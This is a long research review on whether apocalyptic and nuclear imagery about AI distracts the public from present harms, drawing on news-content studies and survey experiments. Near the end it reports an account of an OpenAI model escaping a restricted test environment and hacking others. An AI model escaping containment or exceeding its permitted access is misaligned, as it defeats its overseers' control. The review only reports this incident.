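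If, for example, feeling grew with the square root of the number of victims, a disaster that killed 100 people would produce 10 times as much feeling as a single death, and one that killed a million would produce 1,000 times as much. Each of the million victims would get a thousandth of the sympathy that a lone victim would. Nobody has established that the square root is the right formula, and Slovic thinks the real pattern can be worse, with total feeling falling as the numbers rise. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 and invited them to donate some of it to a charity. People who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

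The mushroom cloud is well suited to produce this numbness because it shows no people. Fiske found that Americans pictured nuclear war in much the same way, mentioning ruined buildings more than injured people and using about twice as many general phrases, such as "utter destruction", as specific ones. Survivors of Hiroshima talked almost entirely about human suffering. In a 1981 poll that Powell cites, 47% of Americans said they were concerned about nuclear war but tried to put it out of their minds, while 18% said they thought and worried about it often.

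Numbing weakens the crowding-out argument. If people respond more to a single victim than to the death of everyone, a story about one wrongful arrest has an advantage over a warning of extinction when both are published. Numbing also raises a different concern, that apocalyptic imagery may produce resignation. A study of high school seniors by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman, covering 1975 to 1984, suggests that the effect varies from person to person. Students who often worried about nuclear war were more interested in politics than other students, while those who thought humanity would probably be annihilated were less interested. Frequent worry was unrelated to the expectation of annihilation.

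Slovic has since applied his work on nuclear decisions to AI. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) share Singer's worry that current systems could lead people into a nuclear war. They add that AI could amplify blind spots in human thinking and flood leaders with information during a crisis.

### Memories of burned cities

The nuclear record is an imperfect guide to AI, partly because audiences in 1983 already knew what a destroyed city looked like. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to win public support for regulating AI, makes this point about the film *The Day After*. Viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people then alive had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Nothing comparable has happened with AI. Zaidi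 and Dafoe likewise warn that governments may have to decide how to control a future technology before it has caused any visible disaster.

This suggests that borrowed nuclear imagery should affect opinion about AI less than the original imagery affected opinion about the bomb. However, Trippenbach and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they describe the film as a success in changing public opinion and policy, because the surveys found no change in what people wanted the government to do.

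People also have more direct experience of the benefits of AI than they had of the benefits of nuclear technology. In 1946 nobody had a nuclear appliance at home, and electricity from a reactor is no different at the socket from electricity made with coal. People had to learn about the benefits from exhibitions and Disney films, which competed with pictures of explosions. More than a billion people now use AI, many of them for homework, translation or office work. They can compare warnings with their own experience of using it, which should make the benefits much harder to hide. That experience is a poorer guide to harms they don't see, and no guide to what a much more powerful system might do.

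The AI debate is also less predictable because public opinion about AI is newer. By 1983 Americans had been forming opinions about nuclear weapons for 38 years, and Fiske thought the film changed few attitudes mainly because they were so long-standing. Most people had given AI little thought before ChatGPT appeared, so their views may be easier to change, whether by apocalyptic images or by anything else.

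## How much news about AI is apocalyptic

One of the four premises of the crowding-out argument is that apocalyptic talk takes a large share of the attention AI receives. In the news, that share was small until at least late 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers English-language articles from outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the articles that described some harm or danger from AI, 7.24% mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and about half mentioned harm to jobs, politics or other parts of society.

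### Counting articles in 27 countries

Allaham and colleagues searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news around the world, for 41 terms such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition". They kept articles from national news outlets whose political leaning the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. Many pages had disappeared or required a subscription, which left 42,853 articles. They used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to identify the articles that described an effect of AI and summarize each negative effect in a sentence. It found negative effects in 16,312 articles.

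Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries into categories by hand. They tested GPT-4o on that sample before using it to sort the rest. The existential risk category covers human extinction, AI that works against human interests, and a loss of control that leads to war or the use of nuclear weapons. An article could belong to several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

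| Kind of harm | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles describing harm | Share of all 42,853 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election disinformation | 50.6% | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, hate speech | 8.3% | 3.2% |
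| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The researchers left out six other categories, including false information and malfunctioning systems, because GPT-4o missed too many examples of them.

Several of the harms that critics call neglected received more coverage than extinction did. Discrimination appeared in 13.0% of the articles describing harm, privacy in 13.6% and economic damage in 25.3%. But extinction came up almost as often as the whole category of content safety, which includes the deepfake pornography on Hanna and Bender's list, and nearly four times as often as environmental damage. Critics therefore have a stronger case that the news neglects environmental harms, such as data centers' water use, than that it neglects job losses, although these figures don't show that extinction displaced coverage of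 other harms.

GPT-4o probably classified too many articles as existential. The researchers had put 38 summaries from their sample in that category. GPT-4o found 36 of them but wrongly added about 12 others. If it made errors at the same rate across all the articles, the true share was closer to 5.7% than to 7.2%. The published instructions to GPT-4o also appear to contain a copying error, since they define existential threats in terms of fairness and unequal access to AI. The category's name was presumably clear enough for GPT-4o to find nearly all the real examples, but the wrong definition may explain some of the false ones.

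### Three percent or seven

About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, which is 7.2% of the articles that described harm but only 2.8% of all the articles. The first percentage is more relevant if the concern is that talk of extinction crowds out coverage of other harms, and the second if the concern is that it crowds out other news about AI.

The higher figure suits the claim that talk of extinction displaces present harms, because it compares one danger with others. The lower figure is more suitable for the complaint that such talk hides everyday applications, since a report on a new way to detect cancer may mention no harm and so be missing from the 16,312.

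One weakness of the lower figure is that the search terms included "virtual reality" and "weapons system", so some of the 42,853 articles had little to do with AI. Piper and Pearman (2026) had the same problem in *The Many Morals of AI* when they searched 12 major news organizations for "AI" or "artificial intelligence". AI was a central topic in only 8,924 of the 48,201 articles they found, fewer than one in five, and some of the rest matched only because they mentioned Air India.

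If as few of the articles in Allaham and colleagues' collection were mainly about AI, and every article on extinction was among them, extinction would feature in about 15% of the articles mainly about AI. Assuming so few is extreme, because GPT-4o judged that three quarters of the collection described at least one effect of AI, good or bad. Extinction appeared in 3.6% of those articles, which is probably the fairest single estimate of its share of AI news.

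The estimate still measures something slightly different from apocalyptic talk. An article about chatbots in schools would count if it mentioned extinction in one sentence. An article that called AI "Manhattan Project 2" to promote investment would not count, because it makes a nuclear comparison without predicting a catastrophe.

### Differences between regions and parties

Articles on existential risk were most common in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0% of articles describing harm, compared with 6.7% in North America. Africa had the lowest share. If coverage of extinction crowded out coverage of other dangers, regions with more of it should have had less of everything else. Europe had more coverage of extinction than North America, but it also had more coverage of content safety (11.5% against 7.6%) and cognitive harm (16.0% against 14.1%), and slightly more of societal and legal harm.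 The Middle East fits the crowding-out argument better, since it had frequent mentions of extinction and the lowest share of articles on societal harm. Africa, with the least coverage of extinction, had the highest share of articles on societal harm. Six regions are too few to reveal a pattern, especially when their politics and news differ.

Worldwide, outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as right-biased mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles on harm, compared with 6.8% for left-biased outlets. In Oceania the figure for right-biased outlets was 23.1%, but the collection contains very few of their articles from that region.

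*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, covers six countries, uses a different list of risks and compares American outlets more closely. One item on that list combines dangerous AI with unreliable AI, and 20% of the American articles fell under it. Only some of these articles were apocalyptic. Right-biased outlets wrote mostly about extinction and mass harm, while left-biased outlets wrote about weaknesses such as safety rules that users can easily get around.

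Right-biased outlets also covered discrimination and toxic content more often than left-biased ones did, in 36.1% of their articles compared with 24.9%. But they complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founders as people of color and that ChatGPT was unfair to conservatives, while left-biased outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of color and on a facial recognition error that led police to arrest a woman who was eight months pregnant. A reader of right-biased news would have seen plenty about bias, but little about the kind that Hanna and Bender describe.

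Right-biased American outlets neglected economic and environmental harm, which appeared in 25.7% of their articles, against 36.7% in left-biased outlets and 40.2% in center-right ones. Talk of extinction could have displaced the subject, but the editors' politics seem a likelier reason, because the center-right outlets also covered it more. Only about 460 of the American articles came from right-biased outlets, so a few busy websites could account for much of the difference.

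### Negative news is not always apocalyptic

Piper and Pearman studied the tone of coverage in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to state the moral of each article, as if it were a fable, and to judge whether the article was positive, neutral or negative. For comparison, they added 4,000 articles from their search in which AI was not a central topic.

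In the study's statistical model, a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions. But American and Canadian journalists wrote about AI more favorably than about other subjects, where the chance was 40.8%, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean they are unusually worried about AI. The articles on other subjects all came from a search for AI, so they aren't a random sample of the news, but they did come from the same newspapers in the same years.

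North American articles also drew more cautionary morals, by 15.1 percentage points. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for the generally negative tone of the region's news, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. This adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because a writer who sets out to warn readers will usually produce a negative article, so the tone is partly a result of the caution.

The words that set North American morals apart included "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias". Most of these suit an article about a dishonest employer or an unfair algorithm better than one about the end of the world. The gloom in American news about AI may come from coverage of present harms rather than predictions of doom.

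The tone also varied by industry. North American articles that linked AI to politics were the most negative, and those on law, media and entertainment were also negative. Articles about health care, computer chips, retail and finance were mostly positive. This counts against the complaint that fear has hidden the medical benefits of AI, at least in the 12 organizations' reporting. But these findings don't show how many positive articles about health care there were, and such articles would not supply the modest stories about cooking and gardening that Chubb and colleagues' interviewees wanted.

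Apocalyptic articles don't fit easily into a scale from positive to negative. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek et al., 2026) examines how leading American news outlets present the costs and benefits of AI, and how much "hype language" they use. A prediction of extinction describes the largest possible harm, but Bender and Hanna would also count it as hype.

### Before and after ChatGPT

The *New York Times* associated robots with weapons long before it wrote much about AI. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examines summaries of the newspaper's articles from 1956 to 1986. In the 1950s, the word "robot" appeared most often in connection with the military, especially missiles, and one article called the guided missile "the almost human robot of the skies". In the 1960s and 1970s, the most common connection was with space exploration.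 In the early 1980s, when fear of nuclear war was high, the newspaper ran its first article about AI taking jobs, its first report of a factory robot killing a worker, and a story about a robot that would prepare meals for paralyzed people. Only 40 summaries from those three decades were about AI and 247 were about robots, which is too few to establish trends.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed the amount and tone of coverage. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, gathered 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after the release. They used software that recognizes the kind of situation a sentence describes. For example, the verb "warn" indicates a warning, with a speaker and a topic.

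The share of articles containing language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became three times as common relative to other kinds of statement. But the total number of articles also grew, from an average of 132 a month to 842. Articles with danger language therefore rose from about 50 a month to 377, while articles without it increased more than fivefold, from about 82 to 465. The articles came from Google's search engine, which may favor recent pages, so the real growth could have been smaller.

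Some sentences that use danger language describe AI protecting people, for example by detecting fraud. To separate these out, two people read 200 of the danger-language sentences from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those from after. Much of the increase came from specific, ordinary dangers such as fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. Sentences about broad or unexplained threats also doubled, to between 28% and 31% of the sample.

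Those vague threats probably include apocalyptic talk, but a phrase like "the risks of AI" could refer to extinction, unemployment or nothing in particular. The data end on May 31, 2023, just after the statement on extinction risk appeared. They include the March letter calling for a six-month pause, but not *Time*'s cover on the end of humanity or the release of *Oppenheimer*.

### Doomsday among the other subjects

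In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) found varied topics in a larger collection of 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts. Their software grouped words that tend to occur in similar contexts, and the researchers named each group. One was existential risk, which included "singularity" and "wipe out", and another was dystopia. Other groups concerned cancer, customer service, job losses and robot vacuum cleaners.

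The published list is a selection, and it shows only that these subjects were present. An apocalyptic group and a vacuum cleaner group take up one line each, regardless of how many articles each covers. In the newspapers, "doomsday" was in the same group as "autonomous weapons" and "campaign to stop", so a search for "doomsday" would pick up some articles about weapons that armies are already developing. Many critics of apocalyptic talk would like to see more coverage of those weapons.

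Anthis and colleagues also interviewed AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, some of them twice. The participants talked about keeping up with the technology, explaining their jobs to relatives and deciding who is to blame when a system does harm. The dangers they raised included racial bias, environmental damage and the power of large companies. One said that words like "catastrophic" made them "switch off completely". The interviewers drew many of their questions from the word groups and found participants through LinkedIn events, so the interviews are weak evidence of what ordinary readers noticed in the news.

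### Front pages, readers and the missing months

All these studies count a magazine's cover story and a short item on a newspaper's website as one article each. Both Allaham and colleagues and Ryazanov and colleagues also had to leave out paywalled articles, which removed some of the newspapers politicians are most likely to read.

Popularity could make a bigger difference. If every article on extinction had five times as many readers as any other article, extinction would account for about 12% of all reading about AI, although it appeared in only 2.8% of the articles. Among articles describing harm, its share would rise from 7.2% to 28%. The fivefold ratio comes from the *Guardian* editor's comparison of two articles, cited by Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, which is a weak basis for such a calculation. But it shows how a subject could be rare in the news and still familiar to its readers.

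An average over 34 months can also hide short spikes in coverage. Apocalyptic articles might have been rare in most months but very common in June 2023, after the statement on extinction risk. If they crowded out other subjects, they most likely did so during spikes like that.

The more serious gap is that these studies don't cover the last two years. Anthis and colleagues' newspaper articles stop in June 2024, Piper and Pearman's in September and Allaham and colleagues' in October. No comparable count yet covers the warnings of September 2026. Piper and Pearman expect their findings to last, because the tone of a region's news changes slowly. That is a good reason to think American coverage is still gloomier than Indian coverage. It is a weaker reason to think journalists still mention extinction as often as they did, because that can change within a day when a prominent researcher resigns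 and predicts human extinction.

### Robots, blue brains and mushroom clouds

Word counts don't measure the use of images. Ryazanov and colleagues' data left out links to images, as most text analysis does. A text analysis of Moratto's essay against the nuclear analogy would record an argument about the balance of power but miss the image of the cloud over Nagasaki at the top of the page.

No published study appears to have counted mushroom clouds in news about AI. Researchers who study AI illustrations have mostly worried about other clichés, which may exaggerate what AI can do but don't show people dying. Vrabič Dežman (2025), in *Images of AI*, calls the dominant style of these pictures the "deep blue sublime" and partly blames algorithms for keeping familiar images in circulation. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, an Oxford researcher objects to glowing brains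 and to robots in thoughtful poses because they make AI seem more human and more intelligent than it is.

In *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a computer to sort news pictures into ten groups by appearance, then interpreted the groups themselves. They concluded that some pictures make AI seem close and familiar, some set humans against machines, and some use colors and symbols to provoke emotion. A mushroom cloud would presumably be the last kind. But this method finds common types of picture, so a few explosions could easily be grouped with other red pictures or cloudy skies.

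The most useful numbers come from Germany. *Codebook on Visualizations of Artificial Intelligence in News Media Coverage* (2024) gives the rules that three people used to classify pictures printed with articles about AI in six German newspapers and magazines. The pictures come from 2019 and the year from November 2022, and the codes include robots, computers, human body parts, angels and devils. In the second period the coders recorded 1,009 objects in 668 pictures. People made up 45% of the objects, usually because the picture showed somebody in the article. Computers made up 13%, and robots fell from 16% in 2019 to 7%.

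That leaves about a third of the objects for everything else, so mushroom clouds were at most a minority of what German readers saw, and their share could be close to zero. These were printed pages from serious newspapers, whose editors had photographers and picture desks. Blogs like the one that put a mushroom cloud above Moratto's essay may choose images differently.

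## Experiments on whether doomsday headlines distract readers

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test so far of whether doomsday headlines crowd out individual readers' concern about AI's present harms, such as biased software. In three studies with 10,800 people, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025, they randomly assigned participants to see different headlines and then compared the groups. This design can show how headlines affect readers' concerns, which a count of articles can't. Doomsday headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe but did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms, although one result in the second study did suggest distraction.

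### Four groups and five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

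Each study had four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers, and a third five about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that any difference between the groups would come from the subject rather than from an outlet's tone or politics. The rewriting may also have toned down the most lurid headlines.

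Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, they rated AI's capability by judging how likely it was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, which mixes capability with likelihood. A person might think AI is capable of starting a war but unlikely to start one. In Study 2, participants therefore gave separate ratings of how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

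The researchers preregistered the studies, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. This stops researchers from searching the results for something striking and then claiming they had predicted it. Across the three studies they registered 69 hypotheses, including the distraction hypothesis.

### More fear of catastrophe, and no less of anything else

The table gives the effects that Hoes and Gilardi report for the doomsday headlines. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The adjusted p-value is corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. A value of 0.00 means less than 0.005.

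| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
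| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised fear of catastrophe modestly, by an average of 0.28 points on the five-point scale. This is equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not changing. The effect was weaker on the ten-point scale and was not statistically significant there after the adjustment.

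In Study 1, doomsday headlines made readers see AI as more capable of causing present harms as well as catastrophe, though the increase for present harms was about two thirds as large. This is the opposite of distraction, and it fits the argument that the two worries support each other. Study 3 supports this only weakly, because its estimated increases were smaller and could easily be due to chance.

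Participants in Study 3 also remained more worried about present harms than about a catastrophe. They thought AI was more capable of causing present harms and that these harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because human extinction would be far worse than job losses. Participants may have given high ratings to anything that sounded serious, leaving little room on the scale to distinguish a serious problem from extinction. If so, the impact question is poorly suited to detecting changes in either direction.

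According to the article's title, existential risk narratives "do not distract". Hoes is more cautious in the University of Zurich's press release about the research, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that talking about long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. Her wording allows for distraction in some circumstances.

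### The fall in Study 2

In Study 2, people who had read doomsday headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. Hoes and Gilardi treat the result as inconclusive, partly because its adjusted p-value was 0.051. If the effect is real, an obvious explanation is that a biased hiring decision seems less important to somebody who has just read about human extinction.

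The adjustment is necessary because a researcher who tests enough hypotheses will find a significant result by chance. If none of the 27 hypotheses in Study 2 were true and the tests were independent, each would still have a 5% chance of appearing significant, and there would be about a 75% chance that at least one did. For all 69 hypotheses, that chance would be about 97%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. With 27 tests, a p-value of 0.002 becomes 0.054. This makes false alarms rare but hides many real effects. A milder method, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by 27, the second smallest by 27/2, the third by 27/3 and so on. It is meant to limit the proportion of false alarms among the results that researchers call significant, rather than to avoid every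 false alarm. The article doesn't name its method, but the numbers fit Benjamini-Hochberg. In Study 3, for example, a p-value of 0.27 became 0.56, whereas the Bonferroni correction would have raised it to 1.

The result is still evidence of an effect after the adjustment, since a p-value of 0.051 is practically the same evidence as one of 0.049. The adjusted p-value also depends on which tests are grouped together. The article reports only two tests of the distraction hypothesis in Study 2, one on likelihood and one on impact. Somebody who cared only about distraction could reasonably adjust for just those two, and the fall would then be clearly significant. Strict adjustment protects against reporting an effect that doesn't exist, but it also makes it easier to conclude that there is no effect.

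Repeating the study is a better safeguard, and Study 3 did not replicate the fall. It found a rise of 0.11 points. The p-value implies a range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2 but not a smaller one. The two estimates average to a fall of roughly 0.16 points, and a real effect of that size would be just about compatible with both studies.

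Study 3 also differed from Study 2 in its participants and questionnaire. It included no British participants, and the article doesn't report separate results for the two countries in Study 2, so the fall in that study could have come mainly from British people. In Study 2 each person rated one randomly selected statement of each kind, while in Study 3 they rated all of them. The control group in Study 3 therefore read every statement about catastrophe, which might have reduced the difference between them and the people who had read the headlines.

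A result that failed to reappear in a larger study gives critics of apocalyptic talk little support. Hoes and Gilardi ruled out a large and consistent effect on how serious present harms seem, at least for a reader who has just seen five headlines, but defenders can't claim that they ruled out smaller or less consistent effects.

### The missing result on benefits

Half of the crowding-out argument is that doomsday headlines make people forget everyday uses of AI, such as helping doctors or translating a letter. If so, ratings of AI's benefits should have fallen. Hoes and Gilardi collected those ratings but don't report the effect in the article's text. They chart each group's average for Study 3 but don't print the numbers.

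Hoes and Gilardi report that participants in Study 3 thought AI more capable of producing benefits than of causing a catastrophe, and considered the benefits more likely. Fear of extinction had evidently not made people forget the benefits by June 2024. But this finding describes participants' general outlook, not whether the headlines changed it, so the article neither supports nor undermines Weiss-Blatt and colleagues' argument about technopanics. Hoes and Gilardi have deposited their data in a public archive, so another researcher could calculate the headlines' effect without running a new experiment.

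### From five headlines to years of news

By February 2024, all participants, including the control group, had lived through the pause letter, the statement on extinction risk and the release of *Oppenheimer*. The experiment therefore measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably seen many already. If the warnings of 2023 had lowered concern about present harms in every group, comparing the groups would not reveal it.

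Participants also answered the questions in the same survey in which they read the headlines, so nobody knows whether the added fear of catastrophe lasted a week, or how reading such headlines daily for a year would affect someone. Repetition could deepen the effect, or readers could get used to it. After the television film *The Day After* aired in 1983, the salience of nuclear war faded within several weeks.

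A more basic difficulty is that critics usually think an article on extinction takes the place of one on wrongful arrests, so the reader never sees the second article. The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the doomsday group shows the effect of an extra warning. A test of substitution would compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups, but the article's text doesn't report that comparison. If headlines about bias raise concern about bias and doomsday headlines leave it unchanged, a newspaper that replaced bias headlines with doomsday ones would leave its readers less concerned about bias than they would have been, even though the doomsday headlines distracted nobody.

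Concern differs from attention. A person may rate bias at 8 out of 10 whenever a researcher asks and never think of it otherwise. People can also rate every issue highly, even though they have limited attention to divide among them. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in the first two studies to rank outcomes, and in Study 1 they measured the importance of other issues in society. These measures would test crowding out more directly than separate ratings, but the article gives no figures for how the headlines affected them.

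Nor can the experiment show what happens in institutions, which often have to choose one subject over another.

### Skynet, Ultron and Siri

These studies used text headlines. The closest experiment on pictures is an older study, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read about dangers of AI, including that it "could spell the end of humanity", and some read that it could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read both statements or neither.

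The researchers also varied the pictures. One set showed the Skynet logo and a robot from the *Terminator* films, along with Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film. Another showed an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. A third showed two friendly-looking robots, and some participants saw no pictures. Combining these four options with the four kinds of text gave 16 combinations.

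Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI. People who read the frightening text averaged 2.41, those who read neither text 2.50, and those who read the hopeful text 2.59. Only the difference between the hopeful and the frightening text was significant, and it was small. People who read both texts averaged 2.55, close to the average for those who read neither.

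The pictures had no significant effect by themselves, but their combination with the text did. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw Skynet and Ultron with the frightening text, and highest (2.70) among those who saw the everyday assistants with the hopeful text. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who knew little about AI needed a matching text to understand what a picture was supposed to mean.

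The gap of 0.48 probably overstates the effect, because it compares the highest of 16 groups with the lowest. With only about 120 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of nearly 0.3 between the highest and lowest. But those two groups saw the combinations in which text and picture agreed most closely, and chance alone is unlikely to have put both at the extremes.

If mushroom clouds work the same way, the photograph above Moratto's essay would have had little effect, since the text argues against the nuclear comparison. The same photograph might make a warning of extinction somewhat stronger. But most people recognize a mushroom cloud as a sign of mass death, so it may need less explanation than Ultron.

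The experiment also provides the best available evidence, though weak, on whether talk of doomsday hides the benefits of AI's everyday applications. If it does, a sentence about the end of humanity should have reduced support for AI, but it made no significant difference compared with no sentence at all. The evidence is weak because one sentence is little exposure, as Bingaman and colleagues acknowledge, and because a person can oppose AI while being fully aware of what it can do for medicine.

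### A warning of catastrophic war

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a report on American opinion by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes an experiment from the late 2010s that tested language about war. All participants read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group then read a short news article in which a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another read that the race could increase the risk of a "catastrophic war", with a quotation from Elon Musk. A third read the same warning with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people instead of destroying civilization.

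Musk's version reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. The other two articles had little effect. Since Hawking's version contained the same warning of catastrophic war, the warning can't be the whole explanation. The difference might come from the speaker or the rest of the article. It might also be due to chance, because testing three articles on two policy questions gives six opportunities for a false positive.

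Participants generally did not treat military investment and cooperation with China as alternatives, and many agreed with both. Those who read Musk's warning were more likely to see the two as incompatible. Critics of the nuclear comparison have complained that it encourages all-or-nothing thinking, and this is a small piece of evidence that warnings of catastrophe can do so. But the two policies are in tension, so these participants may have noticed a conflict that others missed.

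Some people fear that apocalyptic talk about AI leads the public to want a military program. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, which reports surveys of the American and Dutch public, found that media items about human extinction from AI raised awareness of the danger, but the proportion of people who endorsed military involvement in AI development did not rise.

### The nuclear comparison itself

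No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of adding the nuclear comparison to a text or removing it, or of showing readers a mushroom cloud in an article about AI. This is surprising, because researchers could easily show half of a sample the original statement on extinction risk and the other half a version that mentioned pandemics but not nuclear war. Rethink Priorities had found that 26% of people disagreed with the statement. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, it asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the objections into themes. But everyone responded to the same sentence, so the answers can't show how many people would have reacted differently without the reference to nuclear war.

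Large experiments on metaphors for AI are feasible. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research with 8,255 Americans that tested metaphors and other ways of presenting AI. To test the mushroom cloud, an experiment could show everyone the same article about AI, with the cloud above it for some readers and a robot or no picture for others. Readers could then choose among further articles on extinction, facial recognition and medical diagnosis. If those who had seen the cloud chose facial recognition and medical diagnosis less often, that would be direct evidence that the picture draws attention away from present harms and everyday applications.

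There is some reason to think they wouldn't. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a summary of a study led by Tabi Ward, describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Participants read a short story about a danger such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes or the use of AI to design chemical weapons. Some stories followed a single victim, and others gave statistics on the scale of the problem. All of them raised concern about AI, but the stories with a victim raised it significantly more. Slovic's research on donations to hungry children found the same pattern.

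Journalists can already interview victims of AI's present harms, which gives those harms an advantage over human extinction through AI as a news subject, but this only helps if an editor runs the story.

### Stronger warnings and real incidents

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard University, where they heard much more apocalyptic argument than five headlines contain. The attendees' median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

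People who spend an evening hearing about extinction are not typical readers, and half of these attendees already put the risk at 50% or more. Everyone surveyed had attended, so there was no comparison group. Soares works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. Still, the results suggest that newcomers can change their minds a good deal when the argument is long enough. The reported measures all concern existential risk, so it is unknown whether attendees became less worried about anything else.

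The 2024 experiments may also be out of date, because Hoes and Gilardi asked about catastrophe when it was still largely a matter of prediction. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious found that warnings from AI executives had not convinced conservatives in its focus groups (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). When it replaced those warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked others, catastrophic risk began to seem plausible. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. These were small group discussions of messages in favor of regulation, so they provide little evidence about distraction. But if headlines about real incidents frighten people more than the predictions of 2024 did, an experiment with such headlines might find a larger increase or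 decrease in concern about present harms.

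## How different audiences respond to apocalyptic warnings

In October 2025, a sample of Americans compared short warnings about AI, and those about human extinction came last. Eleven months later, after researchers at Anthropic had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, 63% of Americans told pollsters there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Both findings can be true, because people may believe a warning and still not act on it.

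### Eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the October message test with 1,063 people. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly drawn messages, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. The researchers wanted to know which messages would lead people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

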